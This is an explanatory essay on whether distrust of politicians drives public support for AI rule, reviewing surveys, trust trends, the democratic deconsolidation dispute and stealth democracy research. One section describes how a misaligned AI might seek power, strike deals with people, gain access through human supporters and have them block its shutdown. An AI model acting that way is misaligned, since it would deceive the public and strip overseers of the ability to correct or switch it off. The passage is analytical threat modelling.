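# Distrust of Politicians and Public Support for Rule by AI

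## What it means to prefer AI to politicians

Under AI rule, an artificial intelligence system makes binding public decisions in place of elected or appointed humans. Pollsters have asked about versions of it since at least 2019, and large minorities have said they would welcome it. A common explanation is that people who have lost faith in their representatives look for something better and settle on AI. In *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, a New York Times opinion piece, Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota similarly argue that government by algorithm grows more appealing with every month that democracies stay dysfunctional while AI improves.

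Surveys differ widely on how many people would let AI make public decisions. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 41 per cent of likely US voters under 40 supported moving most policy decisions from lawmakers to an advanced AI, if the technology keeps improving. In a 2026 survey across 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, 3.7 per cent chose to have an AI decide community matters for them. Age is unlikely to explain the gap, since two thirds of the international sample were under 35. The difference in questions is a more likely explanation. Rasmussen Reports asked voters to support or oppose a single proposal, while the Collective Intelligence Project let people choose among several arrangements, including an AI that explains the issues while they make the decision themselves.

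### Four attitudes that headlines run together

Suppose a city council is drawing up its annual budget, and a resident asks a chatbot whether closing two libraries would save as much as the council estimates. The resident believes the chatbot's answer. They trust its advice, but the council still decides whether to close the libraries.

Another resident thinks a program would divide the money better than the councillors do. This is a judgement about competence, and the resident may still want the councillors to carry on. Similarly, someone may think a neighbour would make a better mayor without wanting to cancel the election.

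People who want an AI to hold office go further. They want the program to set the budget, and its figures to bind the city until the voters or the council take the job back. In a real but contested case, Albania's prime minister presented an AI "minister" called Diella to parliament in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Its stated task was to help fight corruption in public spending.

Finally, a resident might accept a program that sets the budget every year and that no vote, court or official could overrule or switch off. This would be irrevocable delegation, whereas giving an office to an AI that the council can dismiss is revocable delegation.

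Support can drop steeply between these attitudes, even within one survey. In a 2026 Collective Intelligence Project survey, 47.8 per cent of respondents preferred an AI's help with decisions on spending local taxes, while 28.0 per cent preferred a human's. 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, but only 3.7 per cent wanted it to make decisions for their community. The Rasmussen Reports question was about an AI in authority but did not specify whether lawmakers could take their power back, so the 41 per cent is weak evidence of how many people would accept an AI that humans could not remove.

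Published accounts of this research often confuse trusting AI with believing it would make better decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* has a heading about people trusting chatbots more than their elected representatives, but the evidence under it concerns whether AI could make better decisions. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser, reported the two measures separately for one round of the same surveys in *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (2025). She wrote that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so, while 38 per cent thought AI would make better decisions than government representatives. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, gives similar figures of 56.6 per cent for trust in chatbots and 37 per cent for better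 decisions.

The 58 per cent figure also appears elsewhere with other meanings. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, it is the share who trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives, which is different from the share who trust chatbots. In the organisation's year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, it is the share who think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That result may come from a separate question about local politicians, or someone may have put the trust figure in the wrong place. The figure of 37 or 38 per cent appears in several accounts and is safer to use. Schmidt and Sorota overstate even this result, writing that the surveys found that "people believed" chatbots could make better decisions than their representatives, when a little over a third did.

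### How much authority, and who can take it back

Questions about AI in government also differ in the AI's level of authority, meaning how much it decides. Pascal König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, asked 1,115 people in Germany about six levels. At the lowest two, AI works in public administration, handling routine paperwork at the first level and more complex cases at the second. At the middle two, it informs political decisions, for example in ministries, or assists members of parliament. At the top two, it makes decisions in place of politicians or competes in elections, as one system did in a Tokyo mayoral race in 2018.

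Acceptance fell as AI was given more authority, and only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the scale. Support at each level also seems to depend on different attitudes. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for the administrative and advisory uses. In König's results, its influence was less than half as strong for replacing politicians, where people's ideas of what democracy should be began to matter. Support for using AI to process parking permits is therefore weak evidence of support for AI rule.

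An AI's level of authority doesn't determine whether a human can step in. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) addresses this question by applying a distinction from the debate on military drones to tax enforcement. With a human *in* the loop, the algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks. With a human *on* the loop, it works through the data by itself and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans *out* of the loop, everything is left to the machine. Danaher adds that officials may be unable to second-guess a system that relies on factors too complex for people to understand. This matters for revocability, because officials could keep the formal power to overrule the system without being able to judge when to use it.

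### Algocracy and the kinds of legitimacy

Danaher takes the term "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh and uses it for a system of governance organised around computer algorithms, which structure and constrain how people interact with one another, with the relevant data and with the wider community. Aneesh contrasts algocracy with markets, which constrain people through prices, and bureaucracies, which do so through rules. The term covers far more than AI rule, since an algocratic system may keep humans in charge of every final decision. Danaher explicitly excludes machines seizing control and governing in their own interests. Schmidt and Sorota use the word more loosely, for government by algorithm in general.

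Danaher's worry starts from the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. The argument assumes that public decisions can be judged by whether they reach good outcomes, whatever procedure produced them, and that some people are better than others at finding those outcomes. If decisions are more likely to be legitimate when such people make them, then authority should lie with the knowledgeable few. Danaher extends this argument to algorithms, which people may favour for the same reason. The resident takes this step in moving from "the program would budget better" to "the program should set the budget", which assumes that good results give someone the right to rule.

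Political scientists divide legitimacy, the rightful acceptance of decisions as binding, into three kinds. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, takes the first two from Fritz Scharpf and adds the third. Input legitimacy depends on who had a say, such as whether residents elected the council that wrote a budget. Output legitimacy depends on results, such as whether the budget gets the roads mended. Throughput legitimacy depends on the process in between, such as whether residents can read the accounts, question the officials and hold someone responsible.

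The case for AI rule depends heavily on the results it would produce. König, drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, points out that an AI system optimises goals that somebody has already set, whereas much of democratic politics is arguing over what the goals should be. No calculation can settle how many library hours a mile of resurfaced road is worth until someone has decided how much each matters. Danaher, who thinks both outcomes and procedures count, objects that judging by results alone could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever cruelty produced more accurate verdicts.

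### Political support, technocracy and populism

"Distrust of politicians" is a loose phrase. The standard vocabulary comes from the political scientist David Easton, who used "political support" for how favourably citizens view those in power or the system they work in. He distinguished specific support, which is for current leaders and their performance, from diffuse support, which is for the system, its institutions and its principles. In his theory, diffuse support forms a "reservoir of goodwill" that sustains a democracy through bad governments. Writing just after Watergate, Easton (1975) wondered in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents, a shift he thought could be traumatic for a political system.

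Later evidence complicates the view that specific support declines before diffuse support. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, followed eight measures through 29 waves of a German panel survey between 2016 and 2024. Diffuse attitudes were steadier, but a change in almost any measure tended to predict later changes in the others, in the same direction, and they found no sign that specific support changed first. At least in Germany, disillusion with democracy may turn people against the government as readily as the reverse.

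It also matters which institutions people distrust. Parliaments, parties and elected governments are representative institutions, while courts, police and the civil service are implementing institutions, which carry out or apply decisions. Someone may distrust the first group and trust the second without inconsistency.

Technocracy and populism are rival ideas of who should govern, and both appeal to people who are tired of party politics. Technocracy is rule by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected. Populism sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and holds that politics should carry out the people's will. Caramani (2017), in *Will vs. Reason*, argues that both assume society has a single general interest and that neither places much value on pluralism or accountability. Technocrats would have experts identify that interest by reason, while populists would have leaders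 act on what they take to be the popular will. AI rule resembles technocracy without the human experts, but the resemblance may exist mainly in theory. König found no association in Germany between support for technocracy and support for AI in politics, possibly because people who favour rule by experts have human experts in mind.

### Misaligned AI and its possible backers

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its makers and the public did not intend and would reject. Such a system might seek power even if it does not value power for its own sake, because control over money, computers or institutions is useful for almost any aim. According to the explainer *AI can win a conflict against us*, a weak system might obey humans, one about as powerful as humans might make deals with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to take control.

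Human supporters would be most useful to a system in the middle of that range. People run the data centres, hold the passwords, sign the contracts and can cut the electricity. Supporters could willingly give the system much of the access and control it would otherwise need force or deception to get, and they could vote against any attempt to shut it down. A system far stronger than humanity would need them less.

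Such supporters might not know what they were supporting. Knowing support means supporting an AI's power over humans while aware that humans could not overrule it. A resident who votes for an AI budget officer believing that the next council can dismiss it is not a knowing supporter, even if that belief is false. A knowing supporter does not have to approve of the AI's aims, which may be hidden or misunderstood.

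### The supposed path

The explanation that disaffection with politicians leads people to support AI rule has seven steps. Any step can fail, and people can start at a later one. For example, a technology enthusiast might favour AI rule without having any complaint about politicians.

1. People come to distrust politicians. The feeling may attach only to the present government, and lift when it leaves office.
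2. They begin to doubt democracy as a system. The claim that this is happening in established democracies goes by the name of democratic deconsolidation, and scholars dispute it.
3. They wish for unelected deciders. But disappointed citizens may want more control for themselves; Menzner and Schweizer cite research in which falling trust reduced support for representative democracy and *raised* support for direct democracy.
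4. They come to believe that a machine would be impartial. This is algorithmic neutrality, the belief that a computer's decisions are free of values and interests because no person makes them. It is harder to hold for anyone who thinks about who built the computer, and in Agnew's figures only 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies.
5. They tell a pollster that they support AI rule, which costs nothing and may be a way of complaining about politicians.
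6. A government hands real decisions to an AI, and people accept the results, including the ones that go against them. In Albania, opposition lawmakers attacked Diella at once as a device for hiding graft.
7. Supporters organise to extend the AI's authority or to defend it against people who want to withdraw it. That takes leaders, money and a cause that outlasts a bad year for the government, and it could still fall short of knowing support if the supporters assumed that they could change their minds later.

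## Falling trust in politicians and the dispute over support for democracy

### A loss of trust that stops at elected politicians

The supposed path to AI rule begins with people losing trust in politicians, which has happened in many democracies. For years political scientists disagreed about whether trust was falling, partly because they studied different places and periods. Trust in the US Congress fell steeply from the 1960s onwards, while trust in western Europe rose and fell between the 1980s and the 2000s with no overall trend.

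In his 2026 slides *Does political distrust drive democratic backsliding?*, Viktor Valgarðsson summarises a study in which he and his colleagues tried to settle the question by pooling almost every survey they could find. The 50 survey projects covered 143 countries and about 5.3 million respondents between 1958 and 2019. They measured trust in three representative institutions (parliament, the government and political parties) and three implementing ones (the civil service, the legal system and the police).

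Surveys like these are hard to pool because one project offers four possible answers and another offers more, and a country may have results for 1995 and 2003 but none in between. The researchers reduced every question to a count of how many people expressed trust and how many did not. They then fitted a Bayesian latent trend model, which assumes that each country has a true level of trust in each year that can't be observed directly, and treats each survey result as a noisy measurement of it. The model also estimates how readily each question draws a trusting answer, both in general and in a particular country, so that a switch to a question that draws fewer trusting answers doesn't look like a loss of trust. It assumes that each year's level equals the previous year's plus some random change, which lets it estimate trust in years without surveys.

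The output of this model is in standardised units, so the researchers used simpler regressions to express the trends in percentage points. They included only the 89 countries that had been democracies for most of the period. Between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliament fell by roughly 0.3 points a year, or about 9 points in total, and trust in government fell by about 7. Over the same years, trust in the police rose by about 13 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the legal system hardly changed. Another pooling method gave a fall of 18 points for parliament, from 52.5 to 34.5 per cent, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

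Countries varied widely around the average. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including Argentina, Australia, Brazil, France, Italy, South Korea, Spain and the United States. It rose in six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Most countries showed no clear trend. In much of southern Europe, trust dropped sharply around the 2008 financial crisis, while in several Latin American countries it climbed until the early 2010s and then collapsed. Trends also differed between institutions. In France, for example, trust in parliament slowly fell while trust in the police rose.

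This split matters for AI rule because an AI in public office would probably work from official records and need officials, courts and police to carry out its decisions. People who had lost faith in the whole state would have little reason to welcome it. But on the whole, people have lost confidence in the politicians who make decisions while still trusting the institutions that apply them. Replacing only the politicians would largely address that complaint. Better politicians or more referendums would address it too, and we can't tell from a question about trust which remedy someone wants.

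Trust can fall without distrust rising. Valgarðsson treats distrust as an active expectation that politicians will do harm, and a person can stop trusting them without expecting harm. A citizen who has stopped paying attention to parliament and one who thinks its members are crooks might both say they do not trust it, but they may want quite different things.

The pooled data stop in 2019, before the pandemic. More recent figures from two of the countries with the most discontent show no sign of recovery. In *Is democracy being eroded from within?*, Ben Seyd followed a British panel from 2016 to 2024 and found that trust in members of parliament declined, most steeply after the Brexit referendum. He adds that political trust in Britain recently reached a record low. In *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, Edmund Kelly (2025) surveyed about 5,000 people in the United States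 and found that trust in politicians, parties and the legislature averaged around 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A government shutdown in October 2025 may have lowered that figure.

### The argument that democracy is deconsolidating

Scholars disagree much more about whether people have also turned against democracy. The political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that people had, in two articles for the Journal of Democracy in 2016 and 2017. Before then, most scholars believed that democracies became secure over time and stayed that way. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan famously defined a democracy as consolidated once it is "the only game in town". No wealthy country had ever stopped being a democracy after free elections had changed its government at least twice.

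Foa and Mounk (2017), in *The Signs of Deconsolidation*, objected that this security depended on citizens' belief in the system, which they could lose. They defined a democracy as deconsolidating when a sizeable minority gives up on democratic values, warms to authoritarian rule and votes for parties that oppose the system. This can happen while elections are still free and courts still independent, so indices that score how democratic a country is would miss it. Foa and Mounk wanted to use opinion surveys as an early warning.

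Most of their evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has put similar questions to people in dozens of countries since the 1980s. One set of questions describes several ways of governing a country and asks whether each is very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. The options are:

- a democratic political system;
- a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections;
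- rule by the army;
- decisions by experts instead of the government.

A separate question asks how important it is to live in a country that is governed democratically, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Using these questions, Foa and Mounk found that 24 per cent of young Americans in 2011 called democracy a bad or very bad way to run the country, a record high. They also found that approval of army rule among Americans had risen from 1 in 16 in 1995 to 1 in 6. Support for a strong leader had risen in most of the countries with data from both the mid-1990s and the early 2010s, including Germany, Spain and the United States. They also cited national polls, including a 2015 French survey in which two fifths of respondents wanted to put the country in the hands of an authoritarian government.

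By far the best-known graph showed the proportion of people in six countries who considered it "essential" to live in a democracy, by decade of birth. The figure was 72 per cent among Americans born before the Second World War and 30 per cent among millennials. The decline across generations was similar in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand.

Foa and Mounk looked back at countries where democracy had since weakened to show that such attitudes have consequences. Venezuela had seemed a model for Latin America, but in 1995, three years before Hugo Chávez won the presidency, 22.5 per cent of Venezuelans already preferred authoritarian government and 81.3 per cent said they would welcome a strongman. In Poland, 22 per cent supported army rule in 2012, compared with an average of 9 per cent in the European Union, and three years later it elected a government that began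 weakening the constitutional court. These cases fit the theory, but Foa and Mounk chose them knowing how they had turned out. They acknowledged the need for a systematic test of whether such attitudes reliably come before a decline.

### Generations and getting older

The famous graph compares old and young people at roughly one moment, and the gap between them could be a cohort effect or a life-cycle effect. In a cohort effect, people keep the views they form when young, so a sceptical generation stays sceptical for life. In a life-cycle effect, people's views change as they age, so today's sceptical young people will come to think like today's old people.

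Suppose a survey in 2011 finds that 60 per cent of 25-year-olds and 80 per cent of 65-year-olds think democracy is a very good system. These invented figures fit both explanations:

| Group | Life-cycle effect | Cohort effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year-olds in 1971 | 60% | 80% |
| The same people at 65, in 2011 | 80% | 80% |
| 25-year-olds in 2011 | 60% | 60% |
| The same people at 65, in 2051 | 80% | 60% |

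A survey in 2011 can measure only the two middle rows, which are identical in both columns. Under a life-cycle effect, support for democracy is no lower than it was 40 years earlier. Under a cohort effect, support falls each year as the older generation dies and no equally supportive generation replaces it. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing 25-year-olds in 2011 with 25-year-olds in 1971. Even that comparison can mislead if an event such as a financial crisis has changed the views of every age group at once, which researchers call a period effect.

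### What the critics found

In 2017 the Journal of Democracy published three critiques and a reply on its website, as an *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"*. In one of the critiques, the political scientist Erik Voeten challenged the graph. The survey question does not use the word "essential". It asks people to choose a number between "not at all important" and "absolutely important", and Foa and Mounk counted only those who chose 10, as they said in a note under the graph. If everyone in a generation had answered 9, the graph would have shown that none of them thought democracy essential. Voeten also pointed out that the survey had not asked the question often enough to show any trend.

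The famous graph exaggerated the gap between generations, but a smaller gap remains in many countries when the whole scale is counted. Pippa Norris, another critic, compared average scores on the same question across 24 prosperous democracies and found that younger generations attached significantly less importance to democracy in 18 of them. On the more direct question of whether a democratic system is a good way to govern, approval was lower among younger generations in 12 countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia. There was no significant decline in the other 12, including Germany, France and Spain.

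Voeten then compared answers to the same questions over about two decades, using groups of countries he had defined in advance to avoid picking those that fitted a particular argument. In most of the established Western democracies, more than 90 per cent of people rated democracy positively. Average support for democracy and its alternatives stayed flat, except for a very small rise in acceptance of strong leaders and army rule in developed democracies that were not yet firmly established. Among people aged 35 and under, Voeten found that millennials thought much as young people had in the mid-1990s, which points towards a life-cycle effect.

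In the 2011 survey, by contrast, Americans under 35 were less favourable to democracy than earlier young Americans and more favourable to rule by the army, experts or a strong leader. Voeten took this seriously but warned that it rested on a single survey, in which just 19 people under 35 had called army rule very good. He also found that confidence in Congress had fallen more among older Americans than among the young since 2003, leaving a gap of almost 20 points. If losing trust in politicians led directly to doubts about democracy, older Americans should have had the stronger doubts.

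Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel questioned the size and meaning of the decline. Across seven democracies, average support for democracy fell from 81 per cent in the late 1990s to 77 per cent in the early 2010s. Support averaged 79 per cent in the oldest generation and 74 per cent in the youngest. Differences between generations accounted for only 0.9 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so knowing someone's generation would barely help to predict their answer.

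Alexander and Welzel also argued that people of different ages mean different things by democracy. They divided democracy's supporters into liberal and illiberal groups by their tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. In the oldest generation, 36 per cent were illiberal supporters of democracy and 25 per cent were liberal ones, compared with 15 and 45 per cent in the youngest. In their analysis, the whole decline in support for democracy occurred because the illiberal group shrank. Attitudes to sexual morality are an indirect measure of commitment to free elections, since someone can be relaxed about divorce and impatient with parliament. But across 69 countries, Alexander and Welzel found that where more of democracy's supporters were liberal in this sense, people more often associated democracy with free elections and civil liberties, and less often with obedience to rulers.

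### Foa and Mounk's reply

Foa and Mounk answered that their critics had mostly confirmed their findings. The theory of consolidation implied that citizens would not turn away from democracy in *any* established democracy. Norris and Voeten had shown that they did in about half, and Foa and Mounk thought this was reason enough to revise the theory.

Foa and Mounk also used Norris's own figures for the United States, which showed how many Americans called democracy very good in 1995, 1999 and 2011. Norris had stressed that the young were less enthusiastic each time, as a life-cycle effect would predict. But enthusiasm had also dropped in every age group, so young people in 2011 were more critical than young people in the earlier surveys. The drop is better described as a period effect than a generational one, though it is still worrying if it lasts. Foa and Mounk added that in most countries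 with suitable data, including Britain, Germany and Poland, the share of people critical of democracy had grown faster among those aged 15 to 24 than among those over 65.

Foa and Mounk's newest evidence on young people was weaker. In a 2017 YouGov survey of people aged 16 to 26, only a minority in France, Italy and Poland agreed that democracy was the best form of government. Around 2000, large majorities of young Europeans had answered a similar question positively. But that question asked whether democracy is better than the alternatives even though it "may have its problems", which a disappointed citizen can more easily agree with. Foa and Mounk admitted that the comparison needed some caution.

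Foa and Mounk also disagreed with Voeten about how much doubt a democracy can tolerate. Voeten was reassured that democracy was far more popular than its rivals. Foa and Mounk noted that it was also the most popular system in Turkey while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was dismantling it. They argued that countries where more than 20 per cent of people think democracy is a bad system have been highly vulnerable to authoritarian movements. Their main examples were Russia in 1995, at 43 per cent, and Pakistan in 1997, at 32 per cent. Neither country had much of a democratic tradition, and Foa and Mounk conceded that similar figures in France or the United States might not lead to a similar result.

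The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. There was no general turn against democracy in the established democracies up to the early 2010s, and Voeten's evidence on this is more systematic than anything in the original articles. But the American figures had worsened, and Foa and Mounk had good reason to say that a theory that established democracies are permanently stable did not allow for that.

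### Support for democracy since the dispute

Researchers still describe the later data in different ways. Seyd writes that commitment to democracy has, if anything, strengthened around the world in recent years. Valgarðsson cites research by Christopher Claassen and by Alexander Wuttke and colleagues as evidence that support for democratic principles has remained high, at least in the abstract. Kelly, who combined Claassen's estimates of support for democracy with the pooled trust data, sees a downward trend in both since 1990. These descriptions are partly compatible, because support can fall from a very high level and still be high. The choice of questions and countries also matters. Claassen's estimates draw on questions about army rule, strong leaders and one-party states as well as direct questions about democracy, and Kelly includes countries that the monitoring group Freedom House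 rates as only partly free.

In the United States, support for authoritarian alternatives seems to be a large minority view that hasn't obviously grown. The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 75 per cent of Americans called representative democracy a good system, 26 per cent said the same of a strong leader free from interference by the legislature or the courts, and 15 per cent said so of military rule. The last figure is close to the 1 in 6 that had worried Foa and Mounk more than a decade earlier, although the two surveys used different wording. Karina Petrova's news report *Millions of Americans favor strong leaders over democracy* (2026) describes a more recent study with a similar pattern, in which the vast majority support democratic values while millions sympathise with authoritarian ideas.

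General questions may overstate how firm this support is, since people can endorse democracy without giving anything up. Some researchers therefore make people choose between democracy and something else they want. In the conjoint experiment reported in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025), Americans judged imaginary societies whose features varied at random. They generally preferred societies with the rule of law, political equality and free expression, but economic well-being affected how strong that preference was. Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026), in *Elections Without Constraints?*, found that elections still mattered to people, but that many responded to the idea of a strong, unconstrained leader who would bring prosperity. Advocates of AI rule could make the same offer, since their case also rests on better results.

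### Whether distrust causes support for authoritarian rule

Distrust of politicians and doubts about democracy may both be common without one causing the other. A recession or a suspicious temperament could cause both. Someone who never believed in democracy might distrust politicians because they are elected. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by surveying people only once.

Kelly thinks distrust leads to doubts about democracy, because it makes democratic government look weak and then makes it weaker. People who distrust politicians expect them to fail to solve serious problems. They are also less likely to vote or obey the rules, which makes it harder for a government to get anything done. As problems go unsolved, authoritarian solutions become more attractive. If Kelly is right, the effect of distrust should be small at first and grow over the years.

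Kelly tested it in three ways, starting with 1,553 yearly observations from 83 countries. The main model predicts support for democracy in a country, on a scale from 0 to 100, from support in the two previous years and from trust in politicians the year before. Leaving out the economic and political control variables, it looks like this:

support this year = constant + 1.43 × (support last year) − 0.45 × (support two years ago) + 0.22 × (trust last year)

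Trust is measured in standard deviations, which show how widely it varies across the data. If trust falls by one standard deviation, support falls by only 0.22 points the following year, but that lower support carries over into later years. If trust never recovers, the total fall in support is 0.22 ÷ (1 − (1.43 − 0.45)) = 0.22 ÷ 0.02 = 11 points.

That is a large effect, but it depends on a very small denominator. If the two coefficients on past support had added up to 0.97 instead of 0.98, the long-run effect would have been about 7 points; at 0.99, it would have been 22. Kelly's own margin of error runs from 6 to 23 points. The effect is also slow. In a simulation, support took 30 years to fall by 7 points. The simulation kept trust low and held everything else about the country constant, though few countries change so little over 30 years.

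Kelly's second test used panel surveys of about 59,000 people in Britain and 2,800 in the United States to see whether the same person became more supportive of a strong leader when their trust fell. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything about them that stays constant, such as their upbringing. Support rose as trust fell, as expected, but the effect was small. Going from the top of the seven-point trust scale to the bottom would raise support for a strong leader on a five-point scale by about 0.18 points in the British data and 0.45 points in the American data.

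Kelly also used the British panel to test which attitude changed first. Lower trust predicted later support for a strong leader, but not the reverse. In the stricter version of this test, the effect of trust was less than twice its standard error. That is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although Kelly's table marks it as significant. The evidence on direction is therefore fragile. It also fits poorly with Menzner and Schweizer's German panel, in which changes in one kind of political support tended to predict changes in the others, whichever came first.

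The third test was an experiment on Americans, with 4,796 people in the main analysis. Kelly randomly assigned them to read a passage suggesting that politicians are trustworthy, one suggesting that they are not, or one unrelated to politics. Participants then rated four kinds of authoritarian government, including army rule and a leader who gets rid of Congress or elections, and gave their views on democratic principles, such as respecting election results no matter who wins.

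The passage praising politicians raised trust by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It also increased support for democracy by 0.12 points and reduced support for authoritarian rule by 0.16. The critical passage had no detectable effect on any outcome, including trust. Kelly suggests that trust was already too low to fall much further, and that the most distrustful people may not have believed the scientific adviser in the text.

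The experiment shows that restoring some trust can make people slightly more democratic, but not that losing trust makes them more authoritarian, which would have to be true for distrust to lead to support for AI rule in this way. Losing trust may well have the opposite effect to restoring it, but Kelly's critical passage could not test this because it did not change anyone's trust. The passage that did raise trust may also have improved people's opinion of American government directly, not just by making them trust politicians more. Kelly's estimate that one extra point of trust reduces authoritarianism by 0.4 points assumes that this did not happen.

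### Distrust as a demand for more say

Other researchers asked distrustful people about a wider range of alternatives and found that they leaned towards making decisions themselves. Seyd used the same British panel as Kelly and also found that people became slightly more supportive of a strong leader as they lost trust. But they became considerably more supportive of direct democracy, which Seyd measured by asking whether the people rather than politicians should make policy decisions, and whether respondents would rather have a citizen represent them than a politician. Changes in people's authoritarian values, such as wanting schools to teach obedience, affected support for a strong leader much more than changes in trust did.

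National averages in Britain are consistent with this. Between 2016 and 2024, trust in members of parliament fell, support for a strong leader fell slightly, and support for direct democracy rose a little. If falling trust pushed people towards authoritarianism, other influences cancelled out the effect.

Van der Meer and Janssen (2025), in *Pushing and Pulling*, interviewed people three times in each of four countries: Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Portugal. Distrust consistently pushed people away from representative democracy but did not pull them all towards the same alternative. It pulled them most clearly towards direct democracy, especially supporters of populist parties and people who felt capable of influencing politics. Distrust had mixed effects on support for rule by experts and tended to go with less support for authoritarian rule.

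An earlier Dutch panel study, which Valgarðsson cites, followed roughly a thousand people between 2017 and 2020 and separated those who were always distrustful from those whose trust was falling. Neither group was more likely to want a strong leader who bends the rules, but both were more likely to want referendums and a directly elected prime minister. For each point of trust, lasting distrust was linked to support for these reforms about six times as strongly as a recent fall was. This suggests that the wish for more direct control reflects a settled outlook more than a reaction against the government of the day.

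Kelly's explanation for the conflicting results is that many earlier studies asked about a leader who "bends the rules", which does not clearly mean the end of democracy, and so may have underestimated support for authoritarian rule among distrustful people. But Kelly's own study used the same phrase with its American panel, and the effect there was larger than in Britain, where the question mentioned doing without parliament and elections. National differences could matter as much as wording. A Dutch voter who has lost faith in the government can choose among many parties, while an American usually has only one alternative. This possibility is untested because nobody has yet run Kelly's experiment in the Netherlands.

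Distrust appears to increase people's desire for a say in decisions more reliably than their desire for a strong leader. This is a serious problem for the supposed path from distrust to support for rule by AI, because an AI that made binding decisions would give citizens less say than they have under the politicians they distrust. The studies don't show that most distrustful people are committed democrats. They measure how support shifts as trust changes, and someone can favour both referendums and a strong leader.

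### How distrust can damage democracy without changing principles

Distrust may still help undemocratic leaders into office. Valgarðsson notes that distrustful people are more likely to vote for or tolerate would-be autocrats, even though they do not seem to favour autocracy when asked. They may like a candidate for being an outsider who attacks the establishment and promises radical change. They may not recognise the candidate as an autocrat, or may think other politicians are just as undemocratic. Some see the danger but care more about their grievances.

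At the country level, Kołczyńska and Bürkner (2026) found that higher political trust was followed by better democracy, but only in countries that were already strong liberal democracies. The Loop's *Does political trust strengthen democracy?* explains that trust might do nothing for democracy elsewhere because, in an autocracy that holds elections, trusting the system often means trusting the autocrat. Valgarðsson, Kołczyńska and Tom van der Meer are now testing whether falling trust causes democracies to decline or is only a symptom of a decline that has other causes. They use data from 105 countries up to 2024 and allow for delays of up to ten years, since voters usually have to wait for an election before their discontent can change anything. Valgarðsson's provisional view is that distrust probably does drive the decline.

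If so, people who still support democracy can cause the damage. A voter can believe in free elections, distrust everyone who normally wins them, and choose an outsider who then makes the next election less free. If surveyed about democratic principles, that voter would count as a supporter of democracy the whole time.

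## Why some citizens want unelected experts to decide

People who distrust politicians often want referendums, but some people would leave decisions to unelected experts rather than to politicians or referendums. This preference is the closest human equivalent to support for AI rule, and political scientists were studying it about twenty years before pollsters asked about AI.

### Stealth democracy

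In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most Americans would rather not make political decisions, contribute much to them or know the details. They based this on focus groups around the country, followed by a national survey in 1998. Their conclusion contradicted the assumption, shared by pundits and many social scientists in the 1990s, that Americans wanted to take power away from elites and use it themselves.

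Many people dislike political argument, and many others think it unnecessary. This second group believes Americans all have the same basic goals, so if politicians are arguing and making deals, special interests must be getting in the way. People also hate the thought of politicians using their position to benefit themselves. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse compare people who feel this way to children, who often care less about getting a privilege than about making sure a sibling doesn't get it.

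They called the arrangement that would suit such people "stealth democracy", after aircraft that ordinary radar can hardly detect. Neutral people make the decisions, and the public ignores them most of the time. People can still use democratic procedures to hold the decision-makers to account on the rare occasions when they want to. The public can take back the power it delegates, so someone who wants this arrangement has not agreed to a ruler that nobody can remove.

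If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, distrustful citizens may support referendums to stop politicians from serving themselves, not because they want to vote more often, and they would prefer a neutral decider. A survey that offers only politicians or the people as deciders can't detect this preference. But Van der Meer and Janssen did ask about experts in their four-country study, and distrust was still linked more clearly to support for direct democracy than to support for decisions by experts.

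Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also point to the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Three in four Americans approved of Congress, and trust in government reached its highest level in forty years, even though power had moved towards the president, the armed forces and appointed officials. People seemed content with less accountability while they believed politicians were serving the common good. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse accept that a surge of patriotism was the main cause, so this is weak evidence of how people want to be governed in ordinary times.

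### What the survey questions measure

To find out who wanted stealth democracy, Hibbing and Theiss-Morse asked people how far they agreed with four statements. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) reproduces them, and they were roughly as follows:

- Government would work better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions, and not politicians or the people.
- Government would work better if successful business people made the decisions.
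- What people call compromise in politics is really just selling out.
- Elected officials would do more good if they stopped talking and acted.

Only the statements about experts and business people concern who should decide. Someone could agree with the other two and still want elected politicians to keep all their power and use it more boldly.

The 2022 study put three of the statements to 1,500 Americans in November 2018. It left out the one about business people, which might have made respondents think of Donald Trump. Nearly one in four strongly agreed with all three.

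Hibbing and Theiss-Morse had found more support among people who felt uncomfortable when others argued about politics. The same pattern appeared in the new survey, but the difference was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.08 higher among the most uncomfortable people than among the least uncomfortable, after allowing for things like age and education.

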